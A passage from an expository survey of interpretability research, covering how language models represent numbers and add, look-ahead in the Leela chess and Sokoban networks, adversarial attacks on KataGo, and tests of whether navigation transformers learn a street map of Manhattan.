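| Waves removed from | Periods longer than about 10 | Periods of about 10 or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore do most of the estimating, while the attention layers do more of the work on remainders. The model's mistakes also fit this division. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6.

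When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on sums alone, it did not develop these waves. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained in the same way reached only 54 per cent, but it got every test sum right when the researchers gave it the number vectors of a pretrained model. Pretraining on text apparently makes exact addition easier to learn.

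However, vectors can be periodic without being useful for arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, measured how strongly the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 repeat with period $T$:

$$P_T = \left\lVert \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v_n\, e^{-2\pi i n/T} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $v_n$ is the vector for $n$, and $N$ is 1,000. Every language-trained system examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. A plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

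A spike shows only that the average vector differs between remainders. Suppose a network represented each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. The representations would have a spike at period 10, because numbers ending in 9 have higher digit sums on average than numbers ending in 0. But 37 and 46 would have the same representation, so no probe could be used to determine which one ends in 7. Fu and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a spike can be arbitrarily large while a linear probe does barely better than guessing.

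Real networks can also have a spike at period 10 without encoding the last digit in a way a linear probe can read. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used linear probes to read the last digit from their number vectors. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85.4 for a transformer and close to 0 for an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger. When they replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random draw from the overall number frequencies, the spikes remained but the probe did no better than chance. A usable code therefore depends on which words and other numbers appear near each number.

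Training on arithmetic alone can also produce such a code. When Fu and colleagues trained networks only on sums of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, the networks learned clear codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For these sums, each three-digit token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, including any carry. For sums that fit in one token, the representation varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-2-XL. In base 15, the networks learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, so the periods come from the base in which people write numbers.

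### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole representation. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. They modelled the residual stream at a number $a$ as

$$h_a = c\,a + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \left( u_T \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} + w_T \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \right)$$

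where $c$, $u_T$ and $w_T$ are vectors fitted to the model. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same name for the version with four circles.

Their evidence comes from patching with the fitted vector instead of the real one. They ran a prompt with a different first number, inserted the vector that the formula gives for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, and the real vector raised it by 8.34. Nine principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so most of the helix's effect comes from its periodic part.

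Enough waves can fit almost anything, so the researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order. Patching with that helix had no effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers in their correct order worked on the other 20 per cent. A helix also described the number vectors of Pythia and Llama well.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position of the prompt. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27, with some late attention heads, turn that helix into scores for answers. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 fit the helix for the sum increasingly well and influence the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of the MLPs' influence on the scores is direct.

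They call this procedure the "Clock" algorithm, after the method that small networks use for modular addition. But they couldn't find out how MLPs 14 to 18 turn the two helices into the helix for the sum. They suspected that the MLPs use the angle-addition formulas, but couldn't isolate that calculation. This gap is serious because the missing step distinguishes the clock from the pizza algorithm. Both start with the angles of two numbers and end with scores that depend on the angle of their sum. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a periodic code for the sum than for any particular way of computing it.

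The case is also weaker for Llama, where the helix for the sum fits the last position less well than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional algorithms. Even in GPT-J, the nine principal components did better than the helix on division by 5, on multiplication by 1.5 and on equations such as $x - 7 = 0$, so the number vectors seem to contain more than the helix describes.

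The helix does help explain why a model would use circles when it also has a line. The line in GPT-J looks nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding numbers by their positions on it gives the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80 per cent right. A small error on the line can turn 57 into 58, whereas the circle of period 2 places these numbers on opposite sides.

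GPT-J's mistakes also fit a periodic code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. If the correct answer is 57, the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 support 47 and 67 just as much, and only the line and the circle of period 100 can exclude them. This explains the errors better than a forgotten carry does, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

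### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps round a circle of months, even though months have a period of 12 and earlier researchers found that language models arrange them in a circle.

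Llama's accuracy on month questions suggests that it doesn't add by moving around a circle of months, where the step from December to January would be like any other. With January counted as 1, Llama always gives the right month when the sum is at most 12, as in "three months after June" (6 + 3). It gets 68 per cent of questions right when the sum is between 13 and 24, and 31 per cent when it is higher.

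To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions in the residual stream that they could copy from one prompt to another with a predictable effect. Just before the layer 18 MLP, copying worked in 93.4 per cent of cases for the starting month and 97.5 per cent for the number of months to add. After that MLP, it worked far less often for the starting month, but it worked in 85.2 per cent of cases for the answer.

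For plain addition, the evidence is stronger for the sum than for the two numbers being added. Feucht and colleagues could change one of the two numbers before the MLP only about 60 per cent of the time, but could copy the sum after the MLP in 96.6 per cent of cases. The two numbers may already be partly combined when they reach the MLP.

Copying between tasks is a harder test, because the search used each task separately. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", and did so about as often as it answers comparable month questions correctly. When they copied from month questions into sums, Llama never answered with a month, and in more than 60 per cent of cases it gave the sum they expected, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

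It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. For questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the correct sum (here 30) still appeared in 63 per cent of cases, so the error in those cases must have come from converting the sum to a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in the MLP of layer 18 that write mainly to the directions they had found for the sum. They chose a threshold by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP. All of the neurons that passed the same threshold for months or weekdays were among the 28, and so were all but one of those for hours. They tested the group by setting either these neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP to zero:

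| Task | Intact | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 left in this MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Both tests left all other layers intact. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of what this MLP contributes to addition, but they are not the complete circuit. When only those 28 were left in the MLP, most of the new errors in plain addition involved two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons that help with larger sums.

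The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a neuron in the period-5 group has similar activations for sums that leave the same remainder when divided by 5. It also writes to the plane where linear probes read the sum's angle for period 5. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere.

Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. Each group finds the angle of 18 + 4 on its own circle:

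| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum | Angle | Answers that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

These four periods still can't separate 22 from 2 or 42, because all of them divide 20. The circle of period 50 can, since it places 22 at 158 degrees, 2 at 14 and 42 at 302. But all the periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same angle on every circle. This would explain why sums copied from month questions sometimes came out 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months.

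The shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers more widely, even though a circle of period 20 already determines the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. Neighbouring numbers are only 18 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

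### How one neuron can look like a rule

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two responses to the residual stream and multiplies them. In questions about hours, one response of neuron 8887 is strong if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is strong if the number of hours to add has a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For "six hours after 15:00", both are strong. Seen alone, this neuron implements the rule that if the hour is a multiple of 5 and the number to add is 1, 6, 11 or 16, the sum has a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

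The neuron also fits a periodic code. If $a$ is the hour, $b$ is the number to add and both responses were perfect waves, their product would be

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{5}\,\cos\frac{2\pi (b-1)}{5} = \frac{1}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi (a+b-1)}{5} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi (a-b+1)}{5}$$

The first term on the right depends on the sum. The second depends on the difference between the two numbers, which is useless for addition, so other neurons have to cancel it. Feucht and colleagues found that the outputs of the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points roughly at the correct remainder, so the unwanted terms must mostly cancel. However, the researchers did not analyse the neurons this way, and real responses are not perfect waves.

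This may be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, whose neurons have no built-in multiplication. But it covers only part of what Llama does. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons work this way, with one response depending on one number and the other response on the other number. In plain addition, both responses of every neuron depend on both numbers.

Steering results are also mixed. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the angles in plain addition, then used the probes' directions to set new angles in the other tasks. Averaged over prompts, Llama's answers changed as intended. But this required making the circles ten times as large as in a normal run, and the steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers may therefore also rely on other information about the sum.

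The results for weekdays are the least consistent. Sums that Feucht and colleagues copied from weekday questions came out 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days, and they didn't study how it converts a sum to a day, hour or month. Llama is less accurate for larger sums of months, which suggests that it learned this conversion piecemeal, and it does poorly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. A single model may therefore use a general method to add but an incomplete lookup table to convert the sum.

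### Claude's two paths

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path adds approximate values and arrives at about 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer, so the first path doesn't need to be exact.

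The path for last digits contains features that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls "lookup table" features. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and raises the scores of answers that end in 5. An online review of the paper takes this as a sign that Claude adds with learned heuristics instead of a standard algorithm. Yet Zhou and colleagues described almost the same division, between rough size and exact remainder, as a precise mechanism based on waves.

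A table of the last digits of sums needs 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, while a circle of period 10 gives every last digit with one formula. The feature for 6 and 9 could be an entry in a table or one segment of a circle. A method that describes a model in terms of separate features might make a circle look like a table. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges that the method shows only part of what happens inside the model.

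### Separate rules or one code?

None of these studies tests whether the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled as heuristics belong to a periodic code. Separate experiments suggest that many of them do, and this inference is fairly strong for addition of small numbers.

A neuron that peaks on sums ending in 2 gets the same label whether it implements only that rule or follows a wave. With only the rule, it would be inactive on other sums, but if it followed a wave, it would respond fairly strongly to sums ending in 1 or 3 and be most negative on those ending in 7. Feucht and colleagues found activations in Llama that swing between positive and negative in this way. Reversing the signs of the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition to 3 per cent, compared with 24 per cent after removing them.

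Such a neuron looks like a rule when examined alone and works as one component of a periodic code within its group. Both descriptions are correct, but the periodic one explains more. It explains why errors of exactly 10 occur, why Du and colleagues found that a final 0 is easier to change into a 9 than into a 4, and why the same neurons help with months, hours and plain sums. A list of unrelated rules would have to include each of these facts separately.

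The periodic description is also shorter, which counts in its favour under the proposal to measure algorithms by description length. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each important neuron in GPT-J using a formula with 27 adjustable numbers, whereas a full list would need a value for each of the 10,000 sums. The formulas are approximate, and the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance when they replaced the real values.

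The position of the labelled neurons supports the same conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons in 16 layers of Llama3-8B, 13 of which come after layer 18. If this model forms its sums at the same depth as Llama-3.1-8B, most of the labelled neurons act after the sum has been formed. They would then turn it into scores for possible answers, as the late MLPs in GPT-J do. Most of the labels for addition concern the answer, which fits this account.

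Some of the labelled neurons fit a periodic code badly. The subtraction neuron that favours multiples of 8 has a period that does not divide 100. A neuron that fires only on answers between 150 and 180 is not a simple wave either, and writing its activations as a sum of many waves would explain nothing, because any pattern can be written that way. If Llama kept the size of a sum only as a smooth estimate, replacing the last digit of 578 with a 2 should produce 582, the nearest number ending in 2. In the digit-swapping experiments of Baeumel and colleagues, the model shifted towards 572 instead, which suggests that it represents the tens digit more exactly than a smooth estimate would.

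The studies also cover different problems. Nikankin and colleagues tested four operations on numbers up to 300, whereas the evidence for a periodic code in Llama comes mainly from adding numbers up to 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100, and GPT-J got only 23 per cent of additions right in the wider range, though with a simpler prompt. A model could therefore use one code for 18 + 4 and a looser collection of rules for 226 − 68. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, so heuristics that no shared code explains are most likely to be found in those operations.

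## Do chess and puzzle networks look ahead or match patterns?

Finding a good chess move often requires thinking several steps ahead, at least for people. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a position in which White moves a knight to g6 and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Chess players call this a mate in two because they count only White's moves. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so for them the rook move is the third.

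A person would justify the knight sacrifice by the moves that follow it. This is look-ahead, which means computing later moves in a line of play to choose the current one. A network might instead have learned a heuristic about the current position, such as that a knight check close to the king is often good when a rook can reach the king's file. This heuristic could lead it to the same move.

Researchers need separate evidence that a network represents later moves, that it uses them, and that it compares several lines and picks the best, as a search does.

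### A chess network without its search

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. Leela normally searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network suggests which moves to explore first. The network is trained to predict how often the search will visit each move, which rewards it for reproducing the result of a search in a single pass. It could do that by looking ahead, or by recognising the kinds of position in which a move usually works.

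Jenner and colleagues removed the search and kept only the network, which still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. The researchers guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves.

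The researchers needed positions that are hard to judge without look-ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela itself solved. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the other 17 per cent, so the findings apply best to sacrifices in difficult tactical positions.

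### The square where the rook will land

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that patching would mostly detect what Leela does that the weaker network doesn't. They patched one square in one layer at a time.

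As expected, the altered square mattered most in early layers, and the target square of the first move mattered most in late layers. In the middle layers, however, the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) became unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most important square in each puzzle other than these three had an average effect of only 0.55.

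One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information back to the target square of the first move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

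A heuristic about the current position might also depend on h4 if it checks whether a rook can get there. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Leela has heads that link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from. In the example, the rook heads could still connect h4 with d4, but not with the other squares a rook on h4 would attack.

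For this test, Jenner and colleagues used lines that continue after the third move, so the move had consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to compute what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet. This is the best evidence that it does more than recognise features of the current board.

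A probe could also predict the third move's target square from Leela's activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles, since Leela solves all of them and each has a single best line.

When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's moves, patching that square has little effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse. Either explanation could be true, but a network that simulated the line move by move would still have to represent the reply somewhere.

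### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's target square with low accuracy, but better than probes on an untrained network, and they also found some information about the opponent's replies.

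Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The head in layer 12 responds most strongly when a reply lands on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. It seems to respond to this pattern whether the pattern occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. One would expect a general procedure to reuse one mechanism at different depths.

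But the mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. When the first three moves all land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. For two other types of three-move puzzle, no single head matters much. The head in layer 12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't. This specialisation looks more like a set of heuristics, and Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

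Cruz tested whether Leela compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. Leela therefore seems to use later moves from both lines.

This is weaker evidence for search than it may appear, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability. Leela could assess each line separately and compare them only at the output stage. That would fit another of Cruz's observations, that the head in layer 12 passes information back within each line but not between lines.

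### Solutions that the last layers discard

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose after each layer. Leela rescales its residual stream after every layer, so to apply the output stage to a middle layer, they kept the later layers' rescaling and switched off everything those layers add.

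In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network's early layers preferred queen moves, and later layers preferred greedy captures, then a check and a quiet rook move, before the network settled on the correct knight sacrifice. These earlier preferences resemble familiar chess heuristics. Playing strength also rises with depth. In a tournament between the layers, which Sandmann and colleagues number from 0 to 14, playing the moves read from the input earned an Elo rating of 351, compared with 1082 for layer 10 and 2268 for the full network.

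In many puzzles, though, a middle layer ranks the right move highest but the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They counted only puzzles in which the network would play the rest of the winning line if given the correct first move. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half end in checkmate.

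With so many layers, one of them could prefer the right move by luck. But in 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still on top just before the last MLP, so a single component was responsible for the final change. Look-ahead also worked much as it does in solved puzzles:

- Patching showed that the third move's target square was again unusually important, although the effects were somewhat smaller.
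- Setting the single attention weight in layer 12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was on top in the second-to-last layer, this one change removed it from the top in 29.9 per cent.
- Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

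Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network therefore has information that favours the correct move, but its choice doesn't reflect that information.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play overrides the solution. To measure such preferences, they used hand-written measures from another chess engine, such as the safety of the king. For each measure $c$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

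$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the measure. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 11. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, whereas late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

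The researchers then steered the network against these preferences. Putting less weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the last layer, worked best and recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network newly solved 519 of these puzzles but no longer solved 129 others. Steering in random directions did much worse.

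Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive play could also produce some of this gain. In the general set, the network with the same steering solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved, which had no visible solution to recover. The difference suggests that steering often brings back a solution the network already has, but the 71.7 per cent figure probably overstates how many puzzles the safety preference alone explains. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements this preference.

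Leela's network is trained to imitate a search rather than to solve puzzles, but the training target doesn't seem to explain its wrong answers on the forgotten puzzles. When the search from Leela's training was run on these puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, and the right move got the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. The training target would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, so the network seems to have applied a preference that suits ordinary games to positions where that preference is wrong.

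The last layer raised the tournament rating from 1670 to 2268. On puzzles that the network solves, it also helps the full engine find the solution with less search. But its preference for safety is a heuristic that fails in some positions where a sacrifice wins.

These results suggest that Leela combines look-ahead with general biases for or against certain kinds of moves, and that either can determine what it plays. If Leela used only heuristics about the current board, it would be hard to explain why cutting off information about a later move so often makes it miss the right answer. But look-ahead doesn't always determine the output, since Leela sometimes finds the solution and plays a different move.

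### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found parts of a look-ahead mechanism in Leela, but not a complete procedure. They have come closer to finding one in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have also looked for planning in networks that find paths through mazes and trees, but those tasks have no such irreversible moves.

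The networks here are recurrent, meaning they keep an internal state from one step to the next. Their three layers run three times before each move. They learned by trial and error, with no built-in search and no model of what each move does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count such a network as planning only if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions.

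The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would leave it later and in which direction. Similar probes predicted how the player would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

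Bush and colleagues tried to change the network's plans in levels they built with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for edits at each layer, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

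| Layer | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated the edits to the short route at every step, and these edits may have worked partly by blocking that route. But they edited only the first square of the long route, so the network had to find the rest itself. These results are good evidence that the network uses its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them came from individual examples, such as one in which the network dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one.

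Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's internal state contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, 59 of which store planned movements. For a box that should go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the planning channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

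The network builds a route by first activating squares next to boxes and targets, then extending each piece of the route by about one square at a time. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. An alternative route can then replace it.

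If two routes for a box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This is much more direct evidence that a network compares alternatives than anything researchers have found in Leela.

The network compares routes using a heuristic. Training gives a small penalty for each step, but the channels don't record how long a route is. The network takes whichever route connects the box and the target first. This is normally the shorter one, because routes grow at a limited speed. Taufeeque and colleagues relied on this limit to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

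The whole procedure consists of local rules, each based on a small patch of the board, so it fits the view that a model or a search can be a well-organised set of heuristics. Unlike OthelloGPT's rule for A4, these rules apply in the same way at every square. The network uses the same weights at every square, so its design guarantees this uniformity and the network didn't have to learn it in training.

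The procedure can also work on boards larger than those used in training. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4.

### How strong Go programs lose to a simple trick

Programs that look ahead can still fail badly if they misjudge the positions they reach. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture opposing groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

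This program won 97.3 per cent of its games when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent when it examined ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often just one move before. Yet the program loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without help from a computer.

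KataGo's developers then added positions with such rings to its training. This stopped the original attacking program, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the attacker used a variant of the trick to win 47 per cent of games against the same network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, beat a version from May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even though its search examined 65,536 positions per move. Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders also failed to produce a secure program. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against.

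These failures suggest that KataGo's network has no general way of telling whether a ring of stones is safe. KataGo's developer proposed that the network uses a local algorithm that fails to generalise to larger groups, perhaps because of its convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was the cause by training a transformer-based Go program. It lost 78 per cent of its games against a version of the same attack, so convolution alone can't explain the weakness. But a transformer could also learn a local algorithm, and neither study traced how a network decides whether a group is safe.

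## Do wrong turns show that a network has no map?

KataGo's losses show that it misjudges certain positions, but not which part of its computation is at fault. The same is true of wrong turns by networks that give directions through Manhattan. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concluded from such wrong turns that the networks it tested were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Two years later, another group looked inside one of these networks and found a nearly complete map.

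### Three kinds of route

Vafa and colleagues started with the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides from early 2014, about 3.4 million after they removed duplicates and rides outside Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links, and a typical intersection has two legal exits. A training sequence names a start and a destination, lists compass directions such as "N, NW, E", and finishes with an end token. It does not give the locations of the start and destination or the intersections the taxi passes on the way.

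The data didn't include the taxis' routes, so the researchers generated routes in three ways. The first set contains the shortest route for each ride. For the second, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, then found the best route under 50 patterns of delay. The third contains random walks of up to 100 steps, with the end of each walk as its destination. They trained a smaller and a larger transformer on each set, then analysed whichever did better on routes left out of training.

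By the usual measures, all three networks did well. The next move they rated most likely was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. For pairs of start and destination not in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

Legal next moves can be weak evidence, though. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a simplified Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

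### Same place, same continuations

The researchers therefore built their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. In Manhattan, a state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. Two routes that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. Two different states must differ in at least one continuation, but the difference may appear only after several moves.

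Suppose that a city has four intersections, A, B, C and D, in a line from west to east, with two-way streets between neighbours. The taxi starts at A and wants to reach D. B and C have the same legal next moves, but they differ after two:

| Continuation | Legal from B? | Legal from C? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East | Yes | Yes |
| West | Yes | Yes |
| East, east | Yes | No |
| West, west | No | Yes |

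The routes "east, east, west" and "east, west, east" both end at B. If a network accepts "east, east" after the first route but gives one of those moves almost no probability after the second, it has failed to treat the two endpoints as the same place. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error. The opposite fault is a distinction error. A network that accepts "east, east" at both B and C has failed to distinguish them, even though its next move is always legal.

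To define the scores, let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$. The network accepts a continuation after route $s$ if it gives every move in that continuation a probability above 1 per cent. Let $M(s)$ be the set of continuations it accepts. A network has recovered the map if $M(s) = L(q)$ for every route $s$ that leads to $q$.

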